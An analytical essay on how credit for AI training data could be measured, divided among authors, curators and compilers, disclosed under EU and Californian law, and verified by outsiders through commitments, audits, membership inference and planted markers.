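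Schoenegger and Roth take the better results on pairs as a sign that methods can agree on which of two documents matters more even when their full rankings differ. I think the test is too generous to show this. It fits a new weight for every answer, and the weight can be negative, so a method that ranked all the documents in exactly the reverse order would get a perfect score. This might explain why influence functions and the simpler gradient methods predicted each other's pairs well even though their rankings had a negligible correlation. A reliable reversal is easy to correct when choosing a substitute method, but it could move a contributor from first place to last.

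Reading the documents explained some of the disagreement. BM25 often picked examples that shared a standard instruction or template with the answer. Gradient methods and embeddings tended to group examples with similar structures, such as step-by-step solutions. They also sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, presumably because neither solves a task.

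A contributor's score therefore depends heavily on the method used. A publisher whose phrases appear in a model's answers would score well under BM25, while a team that wrote carefully structured solutions might score better under a gradient method. Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. Agreeing on a method before anyone sees the scores would prevent this, but the agreed method could still be wrong.

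The study doesn't show which method is right, because it didn't include retraining the model with some of the data removed. It also covers only fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on. Pretraining changes every parameter and uses billions of documents, many of which repeat each other, so the methods could agree more or less than they did here. There is some reason to expect less accurate results at that scale. When Chang and colleagues used TRAK to find the sentences that stated a fact among about 300 candidates, it scored 0.401, where 1 means a correct sentence always ranks first. With 19.6 million candidates, it scored 0.001.

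## Dividing credit among creators, curators and compilers

As the melting-point example showed, knowing that data was included in training, or how much it influenced the model, isn't enough to decide who deserves credit. Anyone assigning credit from a training-data record also has to choose who counts as a contributor and how much credit each one gets. People disagree about both choices, partly because they want credit to serve different purposes.

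### Names for the contributors

Scholarship already has two vocabularies for contributors. Publishers use the 14 roles in CRediT, the Contributor Role Taxonomy, to show what each author of a paper did. According to *CRediT role descriptors*, from NISO, the American standards body responsible for the taxonomy, the roles can also describe work outside articles, but they are not designed to decide who counts as an author. DataCite's *contributorType* defines a separate list of contributor types for datasets. The table applies both lists to a training corpus.

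| Contributor | Example | Nearest CRediT role | Nearest DataCite type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Someone who wrote a forum answer | Writing – original draft | Creator (a separate field) |
| Annotator | Someone who rated a model's answers | Data curation or Investigation | DataCollector |
| Curator | A team that filtered and documented web pages | Data curation | DataCurator |
| Archive operator | Common Crawl | Resources | HostingInstitution or Distributor |
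| Compiler | Ai2, for the OLMo 2 mixtures | Data curation, Methodology | Creator or Editor |
| Owner of rights | A newspaper publisher | None | RightsHolder |

Neither CRediT nor DataCite has a good category for annotators. CRediT's "data curation" includes annotating, but in the sense of producing metadata, and DataCite's closest type was written with survey interviewers and observers in mind. DataCite's curator works in a data centre or repository, checking and improving what others submit, which only loosely describes a team that filters the web. DataCite also allows an editor to stand in for many creators, with "(Ed.)" after the name, as on an edited book. That would suit a mixture like Ai2's, although the citation would then omit the creators.

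DataCite's *7. Contributor* also gives a maximum of 10,000 names per record and suggests linking to related metadata for longer lists. A dump of Stack Exchange would have many times that number of contributors.

DataCite (2026) released version 4.7 of its metadata schema in March, with two additions that could help here. A record can now link to a Software Heritage identifier, so it could point to a single file of code. It can also include a relation of type "Other", with further information about it. A developer could presumably write "trained on" there, but an index would have to be programmed to look for it.

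Some scientific databases credit curators for individual records. *Pathway Tools version 28.0* (2015) describes software for databases of genomes and metabolic pathways. When a curator adds a pathway, the software attaches a "created" credit with a timestamp, and curators can earn "revised" or "reviewed" credits for later work. Every curator has a web page listing the records they are credited for. A flag also shows when a curator last searched the literature on a record, even if the search found nothing new. Corpus curators also do a lot of checking that leaves the data unchanged, but no training-data format described so far would record it.

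Roles show what people did but not how much it mattered. Daniel Katz, who was in the working group that reviewed CRediT, argued in *Measuring Contributions* for quantifying contributions as well as naming them.

### Passing credit along a chain

*Transitive Credit as a Means to Address Social and Technological Concerns* (Katz, 2014) proposed a way to credit people whose software or data support a paper indirectly. *Implementing Transitive Credit with JSON-LD* (Katz and Smith, 2014) then presented a file format for it. Each product has a credit map, which lists the people and components behind it and gives each a weight. The weights add up to 1, and a component's share of the credit is divided again according to its own map.

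Suppose a developer's map for a model assigns 0.6 of the credit to a corpus, 0.1 to a fine-tuning dataset and 0.3 to the team that trained it. If the corpus's own map assigns 0.3 to one source, that source receives 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18, of the credit for the model. An annotator with a weight of 0.1 in the source's map then gets 0.018. Shares that arrive by different routes are added together. If the fine-tuning dataset's map assigns half its credit to the same source, the source gets another 0.05, for a total of 0.23. Adding shares in this way would suit GSM8K, which entered OLMo 2 by several routes.

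A Complex Citation Object gives every dataset on its list one full citation but doesn't credit the sources behind those datasets. Transitive credit distinguishes large contributions from small ones and can continue through any number of levels, but the shares shrink quickly. If each product passes on 0.3 of its credit to the next, a source three links away gets 0.027. Anyone who repackages a dataset can also claim a share. Suppose a team republishes the corpus with light cleaning and assigns itself 0.2 of the credit. If the developer uses that version, the first source's share of the corpus credit falls from 0.18 to 0.144.

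Katz and Smith leave the weights to whoever registers the product and expect each discipline to agree on conventions. The sample map for their paper shows how much discretion this gives the person registering it. It gives each of them 0.25, an earlier paper by Katz 0.3, a blog post by Smith 0.15, Smith's software 0.04, and a colleague they thank for discussions 0.01. So 99% of the credit goes to Katz, Smith and their earlier work. The map is only an illustration, and the paper did build on that work, but an outsider could not check whether the colleague deserved 1% or 10%.

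Transitive credit has not caught on even for software, where dependencies are much better documented than they are for training data. *Biomedical Open Source Software* (2024) describes credit for widely used but little-known packages as an unsolved problem. For transitive credit to work, projects would first have to list the packages they rely on in a form that people can cite, in addition to the technical lists used to install them.

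### Calculating shares inside a database

*Data Credit Distribution* (Dosso and Silvello, 2020) calculates the shares from provenance instead of using self-assigned weights. When a paper cites the result of a database query, each row of the result carries some credit, *k*. The *n* stored rows that helped to produce that result row, called its lineage, each get *k*/*n*, and all other stored rows get nothing.

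Their worked example is a small database about drug targets, with one table of target families, one of curators, and one that links curators to families. A query asks for all families with a curator in the United Kingdom and returns two:

| Result | Rows that produced it | Credit for each row |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine Receptors | The family, two British curators, two links | 1/5 |
| YANK Family | The family, one British curator, one link | 1/3 |

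One curator, John Smith, worked on both families, so his row gets a credit of 1/5 + 1/3, or 8/15. The result shows only the names of the families, but credit also goes to the rows for the curators and the links, which an ordinary citation would leave out.

The method needs the query, the lineage of each result and a record of who curated which rows. The real database behind the example, the Guide to Pharmacology, has all of this for its 512 contributing scientists. A language model does not answer by querying its training corpus, so its answers have no lineage in this sense. Silvello accepts that these methods work only inside curated databases that track provenance.

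Building a corpus is much more like running a query. If a developer recorded every match during deduplication, the same rule could pass credit from each surviving document to the captures behind it. The rule would split credit equally among exact copies, because any one of them would have produced the same text. For example, an encyclopedia with eight mirror sites would get one ninth of the credit.

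In *Credit distribution in relational scientific databases*, Dosso, Davidson and Silvello (2022) tested three alternatives to equal shares. One counts the different ways a query uses a row. Another, called responsibility, gives more credit to rows whose deletion would change the result. If the query lists each family once, deleting the row for Dopamine Receptors removes that family from the result, but deleting the row for one of its two British curators does not, so the family's row would earn more credit than either curator's. The third is the Shapley value, which people also use to price training data.

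### The Shapley value of two overlapping datasets

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, in which players earn something together and have to share it. A dataset's Shapley value is the average amount it improves the model when datasets are added to the training corpus one at a time, taken over all possible orders.

Suppose datasets A and B cover much of the same material. A model trained on either one alone scores 60 points, and a model trained on both scores 70.

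| Order | Points added by A | Points added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 60 | 10 |
| B, then A | 10 | 60 |
| Average | 35 | 35 |

Each dataset gets credit for 35 of the model's 70 points. Removing either one lowers the score by only 10 points, because the other makes it mostly unnecessary, so its influence in the strict sense is 10. Crediting each dataset by its influence would assign only 20 points and leave 50 unassigned. Crediting each by the 60 points it achieves alone would assign 120, more than the model earned.

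The right number depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to renew one licence would lose only 10 points by dropping it, so a price based on 35 would be too high. Two owners who negotiate together can threaten to take away all 70. The Shapley value is a reasonable way for them to split whatever they get, but it doesn't predict what happens when one of them leaves.

The calculation also requires a score for every combination of datasets, which means training 65,535 models for the 16 components in the OLMo 2 record. A design like FlexOlmo, where developers can switch off one owner's data without retraining, would make the calculation practical for a few owners, since seven owners form only 128 combinations.

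*The surprising amount of arbitrariness in Shapley-value data valuation* raises a different objection. The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies a certain set of fairness rules, but people who apply it have to make many decisions that those rules don't cover, such as which test to use. With the tests used in the Norwegian experiments, a Shapley calculation might even have given novelists a negative share, meaning that they owed money.

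### When others copy a contributor's work

Copying can change these shares completely. Suppose dataset B is an encyclopedia and eight mirror sites republish all of it. The corpus now contains A and nine identical copies of B, and the model still scores 70. The table shows how five rules credit the encyclopedia. The Banzhaf value is like the Shapley value, but it averages a dataset's contribution over all combinations of the other datasets instead of all orders.

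| Rule | Encyclopedia before copying | Encyclopedia after copying | Eight mirrors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost on removal | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, each copy counted separately | 35 | 6.1 | 48.9 |
| Banzhaf value, each copy counted separately | 35 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Shapley value, copies merged and credit split equally | 35 | 3.9 | 31.1 |
| Shapley value, copies merged and all credit to the oldest | 35 | 35 | 0 |

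Under most of these rules, the encyclopedia loses nearly all its credit because other people copied it. The owner of A also loses credit if each copy counts separately, since A's Shapley value falls from 35 to 15 even though A itself has not changed.

The Shapley value also rewards people who copy their own data. If the encyclopedia's owner submits the same dataset twice under different names, the two entries together earn 43.3 points, up from 35. Nine entries earn 55. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (2020) studies this manipulation and identifies which rules resist it. The Banzhaf value resists it in this example, since a second entry leaves the owner's total at 35 and nine entries reduce it to 1.2. But the Banzhaf shares no longer add up to the 70 points, and the rule treats an owner who cheats the same as one whose work others have copied.

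It is therefore better to merge the copies before dividing the credit, but that leaves open who gets the merged share. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) would put the oldest source first, because people could otherwise make copies to get credit. This is the only row in which the encyclopedia keeps its 35 points. The rule requires reliable dates, which crawl records don't always provide, and a way to recognise paraphrases as copies.

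Transitive credit has no rule for copies, so if the compiler's map lists only the site whose copy survived deduplication, that site gets the whole share.

### Payment, reputation and licences

Wührl and colleagues argue that no single scheme can work for everyone because creators, publishers, platforms, AI companies and users want different things. A novelist may accept training only for payment. An academic may be happy to let a model use a paper for free but still need the citation to build a reputation. Users may want a short answer, while writers want readers to see the original words. One person's wishes can also conflict, as when writers use AI-generated art but expect payment for their own work.

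They therefore suggest negotiating each use separately. The parties first identify who is affected, then agree on what attribution should achieve, and finally choose a method. The method might credit documents that resemble an answer, data that influenced the model, or everything that the developer used. The last option credits data simply for being included, and would be the easiest to apply if developers cooperated.

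On this view, payment may need less detail than reputation does. A developer can pay a group of publishers a flat fee without knowing which article influenced which answer, but nobody becomes known as an expert through an anonymous share of a fee. This seems right for the developer, but whoever distributes the fee still needs a rule for dividing it among the group's members.

Wührl and colleagues point to an agreement between ProRata, an American company, and a group representing 99% of the organisations in the Danish news industry. ProRata's service retrieves news articles and uses them to answer questions, and the company promises on its website to give content partners half the revenue. The publishers decide which articles it may use. The terms of the agreement are secret, and Wührl and colleagues note that it may not reflect the interests of individual journalists. They also doubt that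 better measurement would be enough on its own, because a large company can ignore a fair price if the creators have no power to refuse.

Licences set a minimum for some of this credit. All six Creative Commons licences require users to give appropriate credit, link to the licence and say whether they changed anything. They may do so "in any reasonable manner", as long as they don't imply that the creator endorses them. According to Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026), a developer who trained on a defined dataset such as LAION can simply cite it, while one who crawled the web could cite domains or individual addresses but may know nothing else about the works on a page.

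The distinction is practical, but less clear than it sounds. Citing LAION shows what the developer used, which matters to anyone studying the model. But LAION is itself a list of images found by a web crawl, so the citation credits the compilers and leaves the photographers anonymous.

Creative Commons adds that attribution can be worth more to creators than money, and that impractical requirements can discourage legitimate reuse. It expects attribution to depend partly on social norms, as it does in scholarship.

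### Weinberg's doubts

In a 2024 blog post, Weinberg, who writes about open licensing, listed practical questions he would want answered before supporting attribution for training data. His first example is a developer who publishes a text file of 3 billion lines, one for each item in the corpus. The file would credit everyone, but probably few of them would feel acknowledged. He also asks whether an item deserves the same credit as the others if a model can unlearn it and perform as before.

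Another question is how far back the credit should go. Developers use helper models to filter and label data, and those models had training data of their own. People who fine-tune a model often have no list of its training data. OpenAI has said that building GPT-3.5 taught it how to train GPT-4 more reliably, so the data behind GPT-3.5 arguably contributed to GPT-4 even if none of it was reused.

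Open-source software makes Weinberg more sceptical still. Programs include other programs whose licences require attribution, and the resulting attribution files can be enormous; one runs to 15,385 pages. While updating his printer, he saw a long list of credits that ended with "Ty Coon, President of Vice", an invented name from the sample text in an old software licence.

Others have since addressed some of these points, though not in reply to him. Creative Commons says a long list of links may help other developers even if ordinary users can't make sense of it. A citation index could also count the entries without anyone reading them. For individual answers, Wührl and colleagues would credit only relatively rare material, not common statements such as "the sky is blue". They would also count the data behind intermediate models, because otherwise a developer could escape any obligation by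 having one model rewrite the data for another.

Transitive credit partly settles how far back to go, because shares shrink with every link and a registry could ignore those below a threshold. This would be convenient, but it could also exclude the people Weinberg is worried about. With 3 billion equal contributors, each share is about 0.00000003%, and any useful threshold would exclude them all.

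Nobody seems to have a good answer to the GPT-3.5 case, and scholars never solved the equivalent problem in their own work. Authors don't cite every book that taught them to think, though they customarily mention some of their other influences in brief acknowledgements. Crediting training data would probably need a similar convention, such as counting only data that a developer used directly or through a model's output.

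### Would credit reward volume?

The most relevant evidence on how citation counts divide credit comes from the Paleobiology Database, which collects fossil records from many publications. *Increasing the equitability of data citation in paleontology* reports that papers using the database received a median of 4.3 citations a year, while the papers that produced the data received 1.4. Counting each reuse of the data as a citation would raise the second figure to 4.2. The gap arose because users cited the compilation, not because anyone cheated. Builders of training corpora would probably gain citations at their sources' expense in the same way.

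Counting finer units doesn't guarantee that credit is spread more evenly. *Data Credit Distribution through Lineage* (Dosso and Silvello, 2021) applied its method to more than 1,200 queries reconstructed from about 900 pharmacology papers. A few rows in the table of target families received almost all the credit. The ten curators with the most credit were not the ten with the most citations, so the choice of measure would matter to anyone seeking promotion.

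The same experiment directly rewarded volume. Each row in a query's result carried one unit of credit, so queries with longer results generated more. Dividing a corpus's credit by token count would have the same fault. DCLM-Baseline would get about 95% of the credit for OLMo 2's pretraining data, and a small, carefully written dataset would get almost nothing. Giving each dataset one citation would instead reward splitting, because a team could divide its data into ten parts and collect ten citations.

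Long author lists cause a similar problem in ordinary bibliometrics. *In New Report Clarivate's Institute for Scientific Information Proposes a New Method* (Price, 2022) describes how papers with exceptionally many authors can distort existing ways of analysing credit. If every author of a 1,000-author paper receives a full citation, one reference produces 1,000 units of credit. Dosso and Silvello's method and credit maps both avoid this by requiring the shares to add up to the original amount, though people can still argue over the shares.

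A measure can also be designed not to reward volume. Buneman, Dosso and colleagues (2024), in *Can we measure the impact of a database?*, extended the h-index to databases with a hierarchical structure. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. When the index is applied to the parts of a database, adding thousands of uncited pages does not raise it. Buneman and colleagues suggest that the division into parts could also help to credit individual curators. Applying this to a training corpus would require citations to its parts, but developers who cite anything usually cite the whole corpus.

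These studies cover curators who were not competing for the scores, so they provide little evidence about deliberate gaming. The copying example suggests that gaming would start with mirrors and paraphrases, which are easy to produce, especially since a language model can write as many paraphrases as a credit-seeker wants. Counting only distinct sources, with shares that add up to a fixed total, would remove the easiest gains, but a developer would still have to recognise a paraphrase and find out who published first.

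## Disclosure by closed developers and outside checks

Any rule for dividing credit needs a list of the data a developer used, and most companies that sell access to their models don't publish one. Baack and colleagues write that developers commonly cite the threat of litigation as a reason for disclosing less than they used to. A detailed list would help authors and publishers show that a company had copied their work.

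Competition is another reason closed developers don't disclose their training data. xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued California in December 2025 over a disclosure law. In the lawsuit, it called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

Disclosing the addresses of training pages can also reveal sensitive information and help an attacker who wants to plant text or images in a corpus. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could have replaced 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a public list of image links, by buying expired domains for $60.

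These reasons don't all justify the same amount of secrecy. Privacy can justify not listing every page, but it doesn't justify withholding a dataset's name and version. Publishing a list of sources doesn't let an attacker alter a snapshot that the developer has already downloaded, though it may hint at which sites the developer will crawl next. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues that the major developers all train on much the same public data, so rivals would learn little from a list of sources. The proportions and filters are probably more useful to a rival, and a developer could withhold those. A company has good reason to keep quiet if it fears litigation, but lawmakers have little reason to allow this, because people with a legal claim need the list.

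Some proposed disclosure rules would require too much. A California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the registered copyrighted works they train on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in an article on Techdirt that the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works to compare a corpus with. That objection doesn't apply to naming datasets, because developers know which ones they downloaded.

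Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that even a detailed list would be enough. Such a list would show what a developer included, but not why, or how its crawler chose which pages to fetch. The criticism is fair, but it is hard to question a developer's choices without knowing what they were.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, even if they release the model openly. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Providers of models released before the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

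The form comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The table compares the form's fields with those of a data citation.

| Kind of data | What the developer must state | Identifier | Version | Contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link | Yes, but it need not be persistent | No | No |
| Smaller public datasets | General description | No | No | No |
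| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there are any, and the type of media | No | No | No |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a description | Sometimes | No | No |
| Pages the developer crawled | Crawler, dates, type of content, largest domains | Domain only | Collection period only | No |
| User data | Which services it came from | No | No | No |
| Synthetic data | Names of generating models that are on the market | For those models | No | No |

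The template has fields for a "versioned" model name and the summary's version number, but none for dataset versions.

A public dataset counts as large if it supplies more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images. OLMo 2's pretraining data total 3.9 trillion tokens, so the threshold would be 117 billion tokens. Only DCLM-Baseline exceeds it. Ai2 could describe the other six sources, including StarCoder (83 billion tokens), without naming them.

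For pages it crawled itself, a developer must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it is unclear whether the 10% applies to each type of media or to all of them together. The rule doesn't cover pages from Common Crawl, which counts as a public dataset, so a developer that took all its web text from there would not have to list any domains.

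The template leaves out the proportions of the training data mix and the rules for selecting data to improve the model. It doesn't cover documents that a model retrieves while answering, unless the model also learns from them. The AI Office will not check whether a developer used a particular work. The European Commission only recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a given domain.

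### What the published summaries contain

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin tracks these summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*, which in December 2026 listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

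| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Dataset versions | None | None |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | "Other", with a note about partnerships | Yes |
| Crawler and period | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026 | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Most relevant domains | Categories, such as patent repositories and government resources | Categories, and endings such as .com and .org |
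| Models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed specialised models | Types of model, but no names |

A reader couldn't find any of the training documents from either summary. Common Crawl had published more than 100 snapshots by the end of 2024, and neither company says which ones it used. OpenAI was founded in 2015 but gives a collection period that starts in 2013, so its data presumably includes pages that someone else crawled.

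In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. For Gemma 4, for example, Google listed sectors such as education and government instead.

The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The method scores up to 242 items, depending on which apply. GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 got C and D+. The French company Pleias got A+ for both with one of its summaries, so the template can be filled in well.

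A high grade doesn't mean that a summary names its sources. Bria 3.2, an image model, got B+ and A+. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, its summary describes training only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. The photographers whose images were used to train Bria 3.2 could be as anonymous as the people who wrote the web pages used to train GPT-6 Astra.

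Enforcement has just begun. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The Commission asked about copyright compliance as well as safety and cybersecurity, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

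### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 3111* has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to train generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and when it collected them. The law has no exemption for small companies or open models, but it exempts some security, aviation and defence systems. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law.

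"Sources or owners" is the closest either law comes to a contributor field, and the collection dates are a rough substitute for a version. None of the 12 topics requires an identifier.

Developers have answered in very general terms. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems together in a few paragraphs and names no dataset. It lists the sources as "publicly available data", data from partners, data from users and trainers, and synthetic data. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) goes through the topics one by one, but describes the sources only as publicly accessible, licensed and proprietary datasets.

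xAI argues that even this law violates its right to free speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. He considered the disclosures likely to be commercial speech, which states can regulate more easily, because they help people decide whether to use a model. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains that he accepted that details about datasets could be trade secrets in theory, but found xAI's claim too general. xAI's appeal reached oral argument on 18 November, and Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. A ruling that allows only vague summaries would make a state law requiring proper dataset citations much harder to defend.

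### Lawsuits over removed names

American law does not generally require crediting the sources of training data, but it restricts removing credit that is already there. Section 1202(b) of the copyright statute covers "copyright management information", which includes a work's title, author, owner and terms of use, and any identifying numbers or links. A data citation has similar fields. The claimant must show that the defendant removed the information intentionally, and knew or had reason to know that this would help or hide copyright infringement. Damages range from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation.

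Courts have disagreed about how this applies to training. In November 2024 a judge in New York dismissed a claim by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet against OpenAI. She held that they had shown no concrete harm from the removal of authors' names inside a training corpus, and that their real complaint was about unpaid use of their articles. Another judge in the same court let a similar claim by The Intercept go ahead, and explained his reasons in February 2025. The Intercept alleged that OpenAI had used text extraction programs that leave out authors, titles and copyright notices.

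In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors alleged that Meta had stripped copyright notices from books before training Llama. The judge rejected this claim in June 2025 because he had already found that Meta's training on their books was fair use, so removing the notices could not have concealed infringement. On this reasoning, the law protects an author's name only to prevent infringement, and a researcher who is happy for a company to train on their paper but wants credit would have no claim.

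In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers sued over GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. A judge dismissed their claims in 2024 because they had not shown that Copilot reproduced their code identically without its notices, then let them appeal on whether the law requires identical copies. If it does, changing a few variable names might be enough to avoid liability.

### Proving that a list is complete

Outsiders need a way to check a developer's list of training datasets, whether the list is public or confidential. Most checks can confirm that a dataset belongs on the list, but few can show that the list is complete.

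| Check | What it requires | Could it expose an omitted dataset? |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic commitment | The developer's cooperation | No |
| Repeating parts of the training | An auditor with access to the data and model | Yes, if the auditor picks the right part |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | A proof covering every training step | Yes |
| Membership inference | The document and the model's word probabilities | In theory, but it makes too many errors |
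| Dataset inference | The dataset and similar text the model never saw | Yes, if the tester has the dataset |
| Planted marker | A marker added before the crawl | Yes, if the dataset contains the marker |
| Training data attribution | The training data and details of the model | No |

A commitment lets a developer fix its list of training documents without publishing the list. The developer computes a hash of every document, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one short string remains, which it publishes. If it later changes any document, the list will no longer produce the same string. To show an author that an article is on the list, the developer reveals only the hashes that connect the article to the published string. For the 9.7 billion web documents left after deduplication for Olmo 3, that would be 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

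If the developer sorts the hashes first, it can also prove that an exact text is not on the list by showing the two neighbouring entries that the text's hash would fall between. But this doesn't prove what the model was trained on, because a developer could commit to an honest-looking list and train on something else.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to connect the two in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer gives an auditor the data in order, the training program and copies of the model saved along the way. The auditor then does the following:

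1. Choose some of the intervals between saved copies and repeat the training for them.
2. Compare the result with the next saved copy, allowing for small rounding differences.
3. For the other intervals, check that the model predicts the data it has just seen unusually well, because models briefly memorise recent examples.

Repeating all of the training would cost as much as the original run, so the auditor has to take a sample. If a developer hid a dataset in one of 1,000 intervals and the auditor repeated 50 at random, there would be a 5% chance of repeating the right one. The memorisation check covers all the intervals but could easily miss a small addition.

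A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust an auditor. It proves mathematically that the committed data and a stated program produced the model, without revealing the data or the model. But producing the proof takes a lot of computation. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. OLMo 2 7B has 700 times as many parameters, and training a language model takes many thousands of steps.

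Both methods must also start from the model's initial random parameters. If a developer starts from another company's model, the proof doesn't cover the data used to train that model. Even a perfect proof only shows which files the developer used, not whether a file called "licensed news" contains licensed news or who wrote it.

### Testing for a dataset from outside

Without the developer's help, a data owner can only look for signs of training in the model's behaviour. Membership inference tests whether a particular document was in the training corpus, usually by checking whether the model predicts its text unusually well. But a model also predicts commonplace text well, whether or not that text was in the corpus.

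Duan and colleagues tested several methods for detecting whether a document was in a model's training data in 2024, using the Pythia models, whose training data are public. In most settings the methods barely did better than guessing. Large models are trained on most documents only once or a few times, so a single document leaves little trace. Some earlier tests had looked more successful because the documents outside the training data were newer than those in it, so the methods were partly detecting the date.

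Even a fairly low error rate produces many false alarms when a test is run on a large archive. If the test wrongly flags 1% of documents the model never saw, a publisher who checks 100,000 such articles will get about 1,000 false alarms.

Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many documents. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini and colleagues (2024) compared a suspect dataset with similar text that the model was known not to have seen, such as an author's unpublished drafts. They ran many membership tests on both sets and checked whether the results differed by more than chance would explain. With a significance threshold of 0.1, they correctly identified the training portions of different parts of the Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models, with no false alarms. However, that threshold allows up to one false alarm in ten, which is too many for a serious accusation. The comparison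 text must also closely match the suspect text. If a newspaper's drafts are less polished than its published articles, the test may detect the difference in editing rather than whether the model was trained on the articles.

Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr argued in 2024 that ordinary membership tests can't prove that a model was trained on someone's data, because nobody can measure how often the tests give a false positive. They consider evidence from randomly chosen text planted in the data much sounder, because the data's owner knows exactly how likely a false positive is.

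A publisher can test whether a model was trained on its web pages by generating 1,000 random strings, picking one at random and hiding it in the pages. When a model comes out, the publisher measures how well it predicts each string. If the model wasn't trained on the pages, the hidden string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) used this approach on BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, and could detect strings that appeared at least 90 times in its training data.

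A drawback of markers is that they need to be repeated. Meeus and colleagues (2024) put invented sentences into books that were then used to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They couldn't detect medium-length sentences that appeared 100 times. Longer ones that appeared 1,000 times scored higher than unseen sentences about 75% of the time. A developer that removes repeated strings from its corpus may also remove the markers unintentionally. Markers also can't help with text that crawlers have already collected. And if a mirror site has copied the marked pages, finding the marker doesn't show which site the developer used.

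All these tests need the probabilities a model gives to words, so they don't work directly on a service that returns only text. Even without probabilities, a long, distinctive passage that the model reproduces word for word is good evidence that it was trained on that text, but such passages are rare. The tests also only work for data that somebody already suspects was used and has a copy of. A newspaper could use them to show that OpenAI's summary omits its archive, but not to get a list of everything the summary leaves out.

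### Attribution with limited access

Measuring influence is harder still, because most methods for estimating it need the model's parameters, which closed developers keep secret. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested computing the influence scores on a proxy, a separate model they trained on the same data.

The proxy gave similar scores when it had the same general architecture as the target, even at a different size. Training a proxy with a different architecture to imitate the target's answers did not make its scores similar. A publisher would therefore need to know the general architecture of the developer's model.

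Untrained models also gave somewhat informative attribution scores. Using them could save a lot of computation, but the result means that a high score isn't evidence that a document was in the training data. An attribution method ranks whatever documents it receives, including ones the developer never used.

The approach also assumes that the outsider has the full training dataset. Zhang and colleagues justify this partly by citing new transparency laws, including the EU's AI Act. But nobody could train a useful proxy from a summary as vague as GPT-6 Astra's.
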